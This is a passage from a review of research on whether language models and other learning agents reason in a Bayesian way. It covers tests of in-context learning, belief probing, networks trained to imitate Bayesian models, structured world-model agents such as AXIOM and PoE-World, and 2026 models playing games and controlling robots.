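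*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial of 100 patients to illustrate why failure matters. After 50 patients, the company uses a language model to generate results for the other 50, many times over, to judge whether to stop early. These generated results contain no new information. If conditioning on them shifts the model's forecasts on average, the model has in effect created evidence, which the paper calls an introspective hallucination.

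The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the main coin experiment, they gave a model 50 tosses, had it generate more, and checked whether its forecasts drifted further than a Bayesian learner's would by chance.

- When the models generated 25 further tosses, most of them passed. GPT-4 was the main exception.
- Over 100 further tosses, failures were more frequent.
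- With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of plausible values for the coin's bias. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

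Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in the language models they tested isn't Bayesian. This seems right as a claim about exact Bayesian inference, but the cause of the failures is less clear. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step would lose track in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues kept most runs short for this reason. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the larger GPT-3 because they were further trained to follow instructions, which could have disturbed forecasts that were previously closer to Bayesian.

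### Belief drift in ordinary questions

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions, a far more common use of language models than continuing a series of coin tosses. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in its input. Its own answers contain no new information about the world, so its probabilities for the options shouldn't shift on average.

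On a question that needed common sense, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers first gave the model five answers it had produced independently. They also tuned the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones, which reduced the drift on all three question sets they tried.

But the forecasts the model settled into weren't necessarily good. It got 78% of the common-sense questions right when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers took its belief from a long run of repeated answers. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Reducing drift sometimes brought the model's confidence closer to its actual success rate and sometimes moved it further away. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.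 The experiment also can't show whether the model learns correctly from outside evidence, because the model receives none.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail these tests and ask how much the failures matter for prediction. They measure a forecaster by its average log loss, which is the average number of bits needed to record what happened using the forecaster's probabilities. If a Bayesian model describes the data, any other forecaster needs more bits on average, and the excess equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the Bayesian forecasts and its own.

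They then separate the cost of order effects from the rest. Imagine running the model on the same examples in many orders and averaging its forecasts. The expected cost of using a single order is

cost of one order = cost of the averaged forecast + gain from averaging

and the gain is never negative. Suppose the right forecast for heads is 0.6, and the model says 0.65 when the tosses come in one order and 0.55 when they come in another. The averaged forecast is perfect, so the whole cost comes from order. It is 0.008 bits per prediction, while the toss itself carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A swing of ten percentage points fails any strict test of exchangeability and yet costs a forecaster very little.

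For two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the measured costs were small. After 256 observations, the 7-billion-parameter version needed 0.020 more bits per prediction than the Bayesian on sequences of two symbols and 0.039 more on sequences of four. The larger version needed 0.011 and 0.022. (These figures come from forecasts mixed with a small uniform component, to avoid probabilities near zero.)

These figures can't show that the models are Bayesian, though, because after 256 observations, simply forecasting each symbol's frequency so far gives almost the same results. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with this counting rule on shorter sequences. After a single example, the rule gives zero probability to the three symbols that haven't appeared. The models gave them some probability, as a Bayesian does, and were closer to the Bayesian than to the rule by more than three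 bits. By four examples the difference was about 0.8 bits, and by 256 it had vanished. The short sequences are more informative, but the models also matched the Bayesian less closely on them. With four symbols and four examples, the smaller model was still 0.12 bits from the Bayesian, even after averaging over orders.

The order of examples affects a transformer through the numbers that mark each token's position. When the researchers restarted the numbering at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, with a small loss in accuracy. Small transformers that they trained without position information showed no order effects. But removing position information can hurt performance on tasks that depend on order. On a task where the first example was the relevant one, the smaller Qwen model's loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 when it had no information about which example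 came first.

The effect of order also depends on the task. On a standard exam-style benchmark, averaging over 16 orders reduced the smaller Qwen model's loss by only 0.002 nats per question (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When the model had to answer factual questions from a body of evidence, averaging reduced its loss by 0.10 nats per token. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B on the same task was a tenth as large.

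Chlon and colleagues ask a less strict question than Falck and colleagues did. A small average loss matters most to someone who wants good forecasts overall. It is less reassuring to the drug company, which makes one decision from data in one arbitrary order. The models are therefore pseudo-Bayesian at best, though researchers can measure how far they depart from exact conditioning.

### Recovering a network's prior and posterior

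A learner's forecast of the next coin toss, even if perfect, isn't enough to determine what it believes about the coin. One learner might be certain that the coin's bias is 0.6, while another might think it equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Both give the next toss a 0.6 chance of heads, but they differ about longer sequences. The first gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.36, and the second gives it 0.40.

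Aswadi and colleagues use such differences to recover a network's beliefs. They have the network generate a long continuation of a sequence, record the proportion of heads in it, and repeat this many times. The first learner's continuations would all contain about 60% heads, while the second's would fall into two groups, at 40% and 80%. The distribution of these proportions is therefore the network's posterior over the bias, or its prior if the prompt is empty.

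For a small transformer trained on tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 heads, the recovered posterior was close to the correct one, which is centred near 0.18. The network had apparently learned the prior and was updating it correctly.

In harder cases, a network's prior can differ from the prior that is optimal for its training data. Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on a limited number of tasks, such as eight particular sets of regression coefficients. The best strategy for the training data is to memorise those tasks and infer which one applies, and networks trained on eight tasks did this. Networks trained on more tasks came closer to treating every possible task as a candidate, although memorising would still have scored better. With 32 regression tasks, a network first approached the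 prior over all possible tasks and then, with more training, the prior over the 32 it was trained on. Earlier studies had found both effects by comparing forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues confirmed them by recovering the networks' posteriors. In a task with coloured balls drawn from urns, they also found a shift that had not shown up when forecasts were compared.

The method assumes that a network's own continuations are exchangeable, at least in the long run, which is close to the property that Falck and colleagues found language models to lack. When the regression network received a prompt unlike its training data, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorised prior nor the general one. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network's beliefs were odd or the method had failed. They also don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

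### Training a language model on a Bayesian's choices

A different approach is to train a language model to be Bayesian and then examine its internals. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model suggests one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. The model has to infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

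Earlier researchers had tuned two of the models from the same version of Gemma-2 9B, one on the flights the user chose and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistaken ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared both models with the assistant in four increasingly demanding ways.

| | Tuned on the Bayesian's choices | Tuned on the true answers |
|---|---|---|
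| Recommends the same flight as the Bayesian | 84% | 69% |
| Error in beliefs read from the network before the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Responds correctly when researchers edit its beliefs | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement when an exact calculation uses the beliefs read from the network | 86% | 78% |

The Bayes-tuned model's mistakes were also more Bayesian. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third 17%. The other model gave them 48% and 26%.

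The editing test is the most informative of the four. The researchers inserted a pattern of activity that stood for a strong preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. Random patterns hardly changed the answers. The model tuned on true answers scored 52%, which is near chance, so it seems to make little use of the beliefs that a probe can find in it. The last row of the table supports this. Feeding the probed beliefs into an exact calculation improved this model's agreement with the assistant by nine percentage points, but the Bayes-tuned model's by only two.

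Even in the Bayes-tuned model, the beliefs weren't stored in one place. Editing a single token in a single layer had no effect on the recommendations, so the researchers edited eight layers and more than thirty tokens together. A probe could still read the beliefs in the later layers, but changing them there had no effect. The model also doesn't seem to keep a running posterior and revise it each round. Agreement fell to 56% when the researchers restricted the model's attention so that it could only update round by round, but only to 68% when it could gather all the evidence at once.

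A Bayesian's guesses, even mistaken ones, train a model better than true outcomes do. Training on true outcomes should also lead to Bayesian forecasts eventually, but it probably takes a great deal of data. In the first round, the user's choice depends on preferences nobody could know yet, so it is a noisy training signal, while the Bayesian assistant's recommendation reflects the available evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-tuned model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because it only partly uses its beliefs, which are themselves imperfect.

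### Networks that imitate a Bayesian model

Researchers can also train a network from the start to copy a Bayesian model they have written down. They draw a hypothesis from the prior, generate examples from it, and train the network to predict further examples, repeating this millions of times if necessary. The resulting prior-data fitted network replaces the sum over all hypotheses with a single pass. TabPFN is a network of this kind that makes predictions from small tables of data, and according to Aswadi and colleagues it is the best current method for doing so.

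Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game, in which people see a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which others fit it. They trained a transformer with 30 million parameters on 100,000 artificial games. On 51 sets of numbers held back for testing, its answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at *r* = 0.997. They then tuned the network on people's yes-or-no answers for 178 other sets and compared several models with people's answers on the 51 test sets.

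| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network that imitates it | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Bayesian model with a fitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with a fitted prior and fitted likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network that imitates the Bayesian model, then tuned on people's answers | 0.81 | 0.153 |

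The tuned network predicts people's answers best, but most of its improvement over the Bayesian model doesn't require a network. Fitting the Bayesian model's likelihoods raises its correlation from 0.66 to 0.78, which is four fifths of the way to the network's 0.81. The share is about the same when measured by the log-probability the models assign to people's answers. Fitting the prior alone barely helps, and Lake and colleagues found that tempering the posterior also made little difference.

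This suggests that the main fault in the original model is its strict likelihood, which rules out a hypothesis if even one example doesn't fit it. People are more lenient. After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, but the answers from people and the tuned network fit "even numbers" much better. The network's answers also fit "ends in 6", which the Bayesian model had ruled out because of the 78.

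The fitted Bayesian model achieves its accuracy with 518,569 adjustable parameters, and each hypothesis can spread its probability over the numbers from 1 to 100 in any way. The hypothesis that began as "multiples of 8" need no longer have much to do with multiples of 8. The result shows that people don't reason with the tidy sets that Tenenbaum gave his model. It doesn't show that they depart from Bayes' rule, since a model that follows the rule exactly can come close to the best score. The remaining fifth of the gain may come from the network's freedom to depart from Bayesian updating, but the comparison can't establish that.

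The Bayesian model was still useful as a starting point. A network trained only on people's answers had the lowest correlation of all, because 178 sets were too few to teach it what multiples and intervals are. Starting from a Bayesian model helped in three other areas as well:

- logical rules about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object";
- four of the six classic category structures that Shepard and colleagues devised in 1961;
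- made-up instructions that combine several rules.

In the first two cases, tuning shifted the network towards simpler rules than the Bayesian model favoured. In the third, the network learned typical human errors, such as matching each word to exactly one output symbol, from the answers of only 166 people. In earlier work, researchers had to build such biases into the training by hand.

### Bayesian forecasts without hypotheses

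A forecaster can match a Bayesian exactly and contain no hypotheses. For the coin with a uniform prior, the Bayesian forecast is always

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

A machine that keeps two counts and applies this formula makes the same predictions as a learner who weighs every possible bias of the coin. Its predictions pass the martingale test and don't depend on the order of the tosses. Sampling many long continuations from the machine would even recover the right posterior over the bias, though nothing in the machine represents a bias.

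The Qwen model may work much like this. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of heads from its activity almost perfectly. When they copied the part of the activity that carried this count from one prompt into another, the model's forecast moved more than 85% of the way to its forecast for the first prompt. The model therefore uses the count, but a Bayesian learner and a simple counting rule would both use it too.

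A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, which Falck and colleagues rely on, implies that if a forecaster gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order, its forecasts match those of some Bayesian with a prior over a hidden quantity. This is true whatever mechanism produces the forecasts, so accurate Bayesian forecasts don't show that a network represents hypotheses about that quantity.

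The number game is a better place than coin tossing to look for hypotheses inside a network, because no known short formula would replace its thousands of irregular sets. Lake and colleagues found that their network's activity formed clusters for odd numbers, even numbers, multiples, powers and final digits, although the network had never received these labels. They could also describe its predictions as a weighted mixture of a few familiar rules, and for the mathematical rules this recovered the correct one in 97% of test cases. But the main direction in the activity largely tracked how often the network would output yes, the mixtures could include only rules from the original model, and neither analysis altered the network.

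A stronger test would be to amplify the network's pattern for "multiples of ten" and see whether it then accepted 20 and 90 and rejected 55. The flight recommender has partly passed a test of this kind, since editing its beliefs about a user usually changed its advice in the right way. However, its hypotheses concern only how much a user cares about four listed features, whereas a concept such as *dog* is open-ended.

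## Do agents with explicitly modelled structure learn better?

The Othello networks and the flight recommender had to form whatever concepts they have during training. An engineer can instead give an agent separate parts for representing objects, types of object and the ways objects affect each other, and let it learn the details from experience. Researchers usually test such agents on computer games, which provide a score and take few resources to run. There is far more evidence that explicit structure lets an agent learn from less experience than that it makes the agent play better in the end. How much less experience the agent needs depends heavily on what the designers supplied beforehand.

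### AXIOM: objects, types, motions and interactions

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple arcade games from the screen image, without a neural network. It represents a game with four mixture models. A mixture model assigns each observation to one of several components, much as the Chinese restaurant process assigns each customer to a table.

- The slot model divides the picture into objects. An object is a blob that accounts for the pixels near its centre that have roughly its colour.
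- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
- The transition model is a list of simple motions, such as falling freely or sliding left. Each motion is a linear formula that turns an object's present state into its next one, and all objects share the list.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next. Each of its components describes a situation: where an object is, its type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the agent's action, the reward and the motion that followed.

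If the household robot had such a recurrent model, one component might be "a dog reaches a ball, and the ball rolls away". Since the component refers to types rather than individuals, what the robot learned from one tennis ball would apply to the next.

All four models start small and grow. For each new observation, AXIOM finds the component that makes it most probable, and then applies this rule:

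add a component if the best existing density < α × the density under a blank component

Suppose a blank component assigns a density of 0.01 to a ball's sudden change of direction, and α is 0.5. AXIOM then adds a new motion if every motion on the list assigns the change a density below 0.005, so one bounce can be enough to start a concept of bouncing.

Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge components of the recurrent model, using a form of Bayesian model reduction. For example, if one ball hits the bottom of the screen on the left and another hits it in the middle, the model may at first have two components, each associated with a penalty. After merging them, AXIOM also predicts a penalty between those two spots, where no ball has yet landed.

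To choose an action, AXIOM simulates several possible futures and adds up the predicted reward in each. It also scores actions higher if they are likely to reveal something new about how objects interact.

AXIOM is pseudo-Bayesian in the broad sense, although the paper calls it fully Bayesian. Its variational approximation ignores many dependencies between variables. It also assigns each observation outright to a single component, so the order of the frames can affect what it learns.

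### Ten games in 10,000 steps

AXIOM's designers wrote ten games with the help of a language model. They compared AXIOM with two neural agents known for learning quickly, and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each game. BBF learns which actions earn reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a neural model of the game and practises inside it. The table shows the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

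| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

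In the paper's table, AXIOM has the highest average on six games but scores below both neural rivals on Cross and Drive, although the paper says it matched or beat them on every game. Its lead over DreamerV3 on Impact, one of the six, is small compared with the variation between runs. On Gold and Hunt, the neural agents had hardly begun to learn.

Merging accounts for much of the success on those two games, which require the agent to apply what it learns in one part of the screen to another. Without merging, AXIOM's score on Hunt fell from 206 to 48, which is still well above 4 and 6, so the rest of the design helps too. Merging hurt performance on Cross because, according to the paper, merging early reduces the credit for informative actions, so the agent explores less.

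The losses on Cross and Drive don't seem to come from the division into objects. When the designers removed the credit for informative actions, AXIOM scored −7 on Cross and −32 on Drive, better than both rivals. Setting by hand how close two objects must be to interact in each game also raised AXIOM's score above the standard version's on nine of the ten games, which shows how much a little extra knowledge can help an agent that has only 10,000 steps.

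AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its explicit structure makes some faults easy to fix. When the designers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM classified them as new types and had to relearn how they behave. The designers could prevent this by making the identity model use only shape.

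These results show that the whole design learns quickly, but they don't isolate the effect of explicit concepts. AXIOM differs from the neural agents in how it learns and plans, and it received full-size images while they received shrunken ones. Its designers also made the games, using single-coloured shapes that the slot model can easily separate. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) observes that AXIOM assumes distinct objects, few interactions and motion in nearly linear pieces, which is how arcade games work. AXIOM's designers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions and that an agent for more complex games would need to discover its own. They also report that the neural agents improved with more training in the games where they had played no better than chance after 10,000 steps.

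### PoE-World: one law per program

AXIOM can learn only laws that fit its four models. A computer program can express almost any law, so several researchers have built agents whose world model is a program. In theory-based reinforcement learning, which Tsividis and colleagues introduced in 2021, the programs resemble people's intuitive theories of how a game works. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) notes that these agents search for theories built from components that people designed to suit the test games.

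A language model can replace the hand-made building blocks, because it can write programs about players, walls and keys. *WorldCoder* (2024) has a language model write one Python program that describes the entire game, and revise it until it reproduces what the agent has seen. This works in simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that searching for one large program becomes hopeless in richer games, and asks the language model for hundreds of small ones instead.

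Each small program states one causal law. One might say that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. PoE-World turns each program into a probability distribution by putting most of the probability on the program's prediction and spreading a little over the alternatives. If a program says nothing about some feature, its distribution for that feature is uniform. PoE-World then multiplies the distributions, after raising each to the power of a weight θ:

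P(next state) ∝ P₁(next state)^θ₁ × P₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable. PoE-World discards programs with low weights and repeats the process as more play comes in.

PoE-World's programs can all be true at once, so the weighted list of them isn't a posterior, although it looks like one. A posterior treats hypotheses as rivals of which one is true, and the learner averages their forecasts. PoE-World multiplies them. Suppose that 100 programs forecast which of ten places a ball will move to. One program gives 0.91 to one place and 0.01 to each of the others, while the remaining 99 give every place 0.1. Multiplying the forecasts with weights of 1 and normalizing keeps the favoured place at 0.91, because the uniform forecasts change nothing, whereas an equal average would lower it to 0.11.

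The weights aren't probabilities either. They needn't add up to one, no prior constrains them, and the optimiser returns a single best set with no measure of its uncertainty. A law with one example in the recorded play can get as high a weight as a law with a hundred. Fitting does handle duplicate laws sensibly, since two copies of the same law can split one weight between them. This is the same remedy as tempering testimony that only repeats what another person said.

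Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game known for its rare rewards, a score of 100 means that the player has collected the first key. The altered versions of these games rearrange familiar objects, so altered Pong, for example, has three balls and three opponents. PPO is a standard neural agent that learns by trial and error without a world model.

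| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World needed at most 3,000 steps of its own play and did best among the agents with little experience. But it lost at Pong by about 12 points, whereas PPO won by 17 after long training. The scores of 100 are also less reliable than they look, because in a separate count the planner succeeded in five of nine tries on the original maze and four of nine on the altered one.

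PoE-World and WorldCoder had help that PPO lacked. Both received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that showed how things in the game behave, though it did not include reaching the key. They also received a list of objects, with their positions and speeds, from a detector. The researchers had to repair this detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. PoE-World therefore starts with some of the information that AXIOM has to learn from pixels.

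WorldCoder is the fairer comparison because it had the same help. It never reached the key. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's programs had more than 4,000 lines and included how platforms and ladders limit movement. On random frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the whole next scene correctly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. Both agents have explicit structure, so this shows an advantage of many separate laws over a single program. As Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out, a neural network can also consist of separate parts.

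### Good players with poor models

PoE-World has an explicit ball in its model of Pong and plays badly, while some neural agents play well even though their models seem to represent the ball poorly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the world models of several strong neural agents, including DreamerV3, and trained new players entirely inside them. A player should be able to learn the game from an accurate model alone, but the simulated games went wrong, often in ways that involved the ball. The paper takes this as a sign that the models hadn't properly learned the concept of a ball. Across 26 Atari games, players trained in DreamerV3's frozen model did worse than DreamerV3's usual player in 23. Each agent had only one training run, so the individual comparisons are uncertain, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

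A neural agent can do well despite this because it keeps playing the real game and so corrects the mistakes that affect its score. An agent that plans with a written model has to search through possible futures, which can be hard even when the model is correct.

In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a single program for each of four Atari games, using a selection of informative moments and a file describing the objects, actions and layout. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead for 48.7% of the moves the planner chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's model. This weakens the claim that one program can't describe an Atari game, although the file supplied information such as where the walls are.

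Yet the better predictions didn't produce better play. A language-model planner completed five of eight subgoals with either model, and also when it guessed the outcomes itself. The fifth subgoal is picking up the key that earned PoE-World its 100 points. PoE-World's own planner didn't finish within the time limit, so Dong and colleagues ran its model without that planner, which means this isn't a rerun of the original test. Across all four games and five planners, play was at least as good with the more accurate of two models in 44 of 56 comparisons, but strictly better in only 16.

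### Programs for things the agent can't see

PoE-World avoids hidden variables. Each program can use the full history of the game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because adding a hidden variable, such as how long the player has been falling, would require changing every program that depends on it. Other program-writing agents infer the hidden state.

Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, have a language model write four short probabilistic programs, which describe how an episode begins, how actions change the hidden state, what the agent observes and what reward it gets. In a classic puzzle, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. The agent starts by treating both doors as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After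 one growl from the left, its probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.85, and after a second it is 0.97.

To learn the programs, their agent looks at the true hidden states after each episode, which a robot in a cluttered kitchen could never do. Pinductor, an agent by Six and colleagues, learns without seeing them. For each candidate set of programs, it guesses many possible hidden states, runs each forward, and gives more weight to those whose predicted observations match the real ones. If no guessed state can explain what the agent saw, Pinductor gives the candidate a low score and sends the failures to the language model, which tries again.

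Pinductor started with ten demonstrations and played only three episodes of its own. In small grid worlds, it did about as well as the agent that saw the hidden states. It also did about as well overall as a DreamerV3 agent that had the same demonstrations and a thousand episodes of play, ahead on some tasks and behind on others. On a task with lava, the first draft of the programs won 8% of the time and the full procedure won 83%, so the language model's prior knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

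Hidden states did matter in a block-stacking puzzle, where the better-informed agent won every game and Pinductor won 60%. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to one rule that the demonstrations left unclear, about what the gripper does at the end of the row. The procedure was also unreliable. Given the same request fifty times, the language model returned an exactly correct model of the puzzle 36% of the time.

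Pinductor infers the values of hidden variables, but people still choose most of the vocabulary. The language model receives a task description and a list of named fields, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. Six and colleagues also write the measure of how different two observations are by hand. An early attempt at pole balancing, where observations are continuous, went poorly.

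The updating in Pinductor is approximately Bayesian within one set of programs but not between sets, since the agent picks one from among those with nearly the best score. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, come closer to a posterior over theories. One language model proposes a theory in English, and another predicts events with the theory in its prompt. The new theory replaces the old one with probability

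min(1, P(data | new theory) / P(data | old theory))

WorldLLM thus accepts a new theory half the time if it makes the data half as probable. If the first model were equally likely to propose a change and its reversal, a long run of these steps would sample from the posterior. But language models are more likely to propose some theories than others, and WorldLLM takes only five steps before it collects new data. The accepted theories still improved predictions in a text game about growing plants and animals, especially when the agent gathered varied evidence.

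### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building in human knowledge is a mistake in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly designed systems around their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. Sutton recommended building in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure itself.

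The results for AXIOM and PoE-World fit this pattern closely. Both lead when experience is scarce, and PPO overtakes PoE-World at Pong when experience is plentiful. Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample, but only up to 20 million steps and with a demonstration.

Critics replied that the winning methods contain human insight too. Rodney Brooks pointed to convolutional networks, whose designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued that general methods win when data are abundant, but that an agent with little data, or in a new kind of situation, needs a model of how its data arise. For example, a household robot has to learn that plates break without breaking a large number of them. Welling gives the stronger defence of explicit structure, but he assumes that a general method has to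 learn each task from scratch.

### General-purpose models on games and robots

The large language models of 2026 start with knowledge from their training. In the spring, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported that Julian Togelius and colleagues thought a language model would almost certainly fail at a game it hadn't seen before. By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

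Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra also finished a commercial three-dimensional puzzle game, which paused while it was thinking. In the same month, Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) recalls believing in January that a language model would win only with a carefully handmade harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra wrote the winning harness itself, including its helper programs and memory files. This is close to what Sutton would have predicted. However, Astra could consult NetHack's source code, and a great deal of advice about both games is available online, so neither result shows learning from little experience.

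Results on robots vary more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews an experiment in which six leading models moved a robot's gripper one command at a time. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 44% of episodes, with Astra the highest. In another experiment, a system using Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks, while two neural policies trained for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. Success evidently depends a lot on how the system turns the model's understanding into movement.

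None of these models contains a list of objects and interactions supplied by a designer. As of late 2026, an agent does not need built-in concepts to play well. But the models often write explicit rules while they play, and some experiments measure how much this helps.

### Networks that write their own rules

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, had the same models play 120 browser games with two harnesses. With VISTA, an existing harness, each call to the model produces at most one action. With AutoPILOT, the model can also send a sequence of actions or write a short program that reads the screen and plays by itself. One such program, for a shooting game, treats the middle of a patch of blue pixels near the bottom of the screen as the player's ship and a nearby patch of bright magenta as a threat. It moves the ship away from threats while firing. These are crude concepts of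 *ship* and *bullet*, which the model wrote during the game.

When the games kept running during model calls, GPT-6.1 Sol won 68.6% of the time with AutoPILOT and 38.3% with VISTA. Speed explains much of the difference, since a model call took about six seconds and a program step took 0.4 seconds. When the games were paused during each call, AutoPILOT still led by 73.1% to 56.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit rules either, because the 100-call limit allowed VISTA at most 100 actions, while an AutoPILOT agent could take up to 2,000.

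In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote complete control programs after reading the games' source code. On 15 of 16 tasks, the programs outscored neural agents that learn without a world model. To reach 80% success at finding a key and opening a door, Astra needed 1,789 steps of play, and DreamerV3 needed 400,000. These counts don't include what Astra learned before it saw the task.

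Access to source code is a large advantage, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests without it. Astra did better with the code on eight tasks, worse on three and equally well on five, and its programs solved all four grid-world tasks either way. The code specified that each wall in a four-room maze has exactly one gap, so Astra could infer walls it hadn't seen, which reduced its average number of moves from 34.4 to 28.4.

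Astra's programs did poorly on tasks where the skill is hard to write as rules. When Astra learned only from recorded data, its programs averaged 59.9 on running and hopping tasks, compared with 80.6 for the best neural method. On tasks with a simulated hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that only imitated the recordings. In one running task, Astra fitted a statistical curve from positions to movements instead of writing rules. Explicit concepts seem to help most when a few of them are enough to determine what to do, as in tasks with keys and doors.

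Written rules can also be brittle. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the agent's view in the key-and-door task, success fell from 100% to 0%. Astra then revised the program once, without any further play, and success returned to 100%. But in a battle game with reduced sight, the revised program won under 2% of the time, while a neural method trained for that condition won 95%.

Astra's programs in this experiment specify actions, while *Algebraic World Model* (2026) has a network write programs that describe how the world works. Its system, AWM, gives Claude Opus 5 an empty "concept book" at the start of each game. The model plays, writes concepts as small programs, tests them against recorded events and withdraws those it finds faulty. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote 742 concepts and withdrew 143. AWM then organised the rest into 170 types of object and 283 rules, typically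 about six types and ten rules per game. AWM completed every level, with a score of 99.9.

Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, but the conditions differ too much to credit the whole improvement to the concept book. Zhao and colleagues report that VISTA also brought a model to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by giving it visual memory and letting it look back at earlier frames, so a top score doesn't require an explicit model of the game. An explicit model does let other people and programs check what the agent has learned, and AWM's designers translated the models of all 25 games into the proof-checking language Lean.
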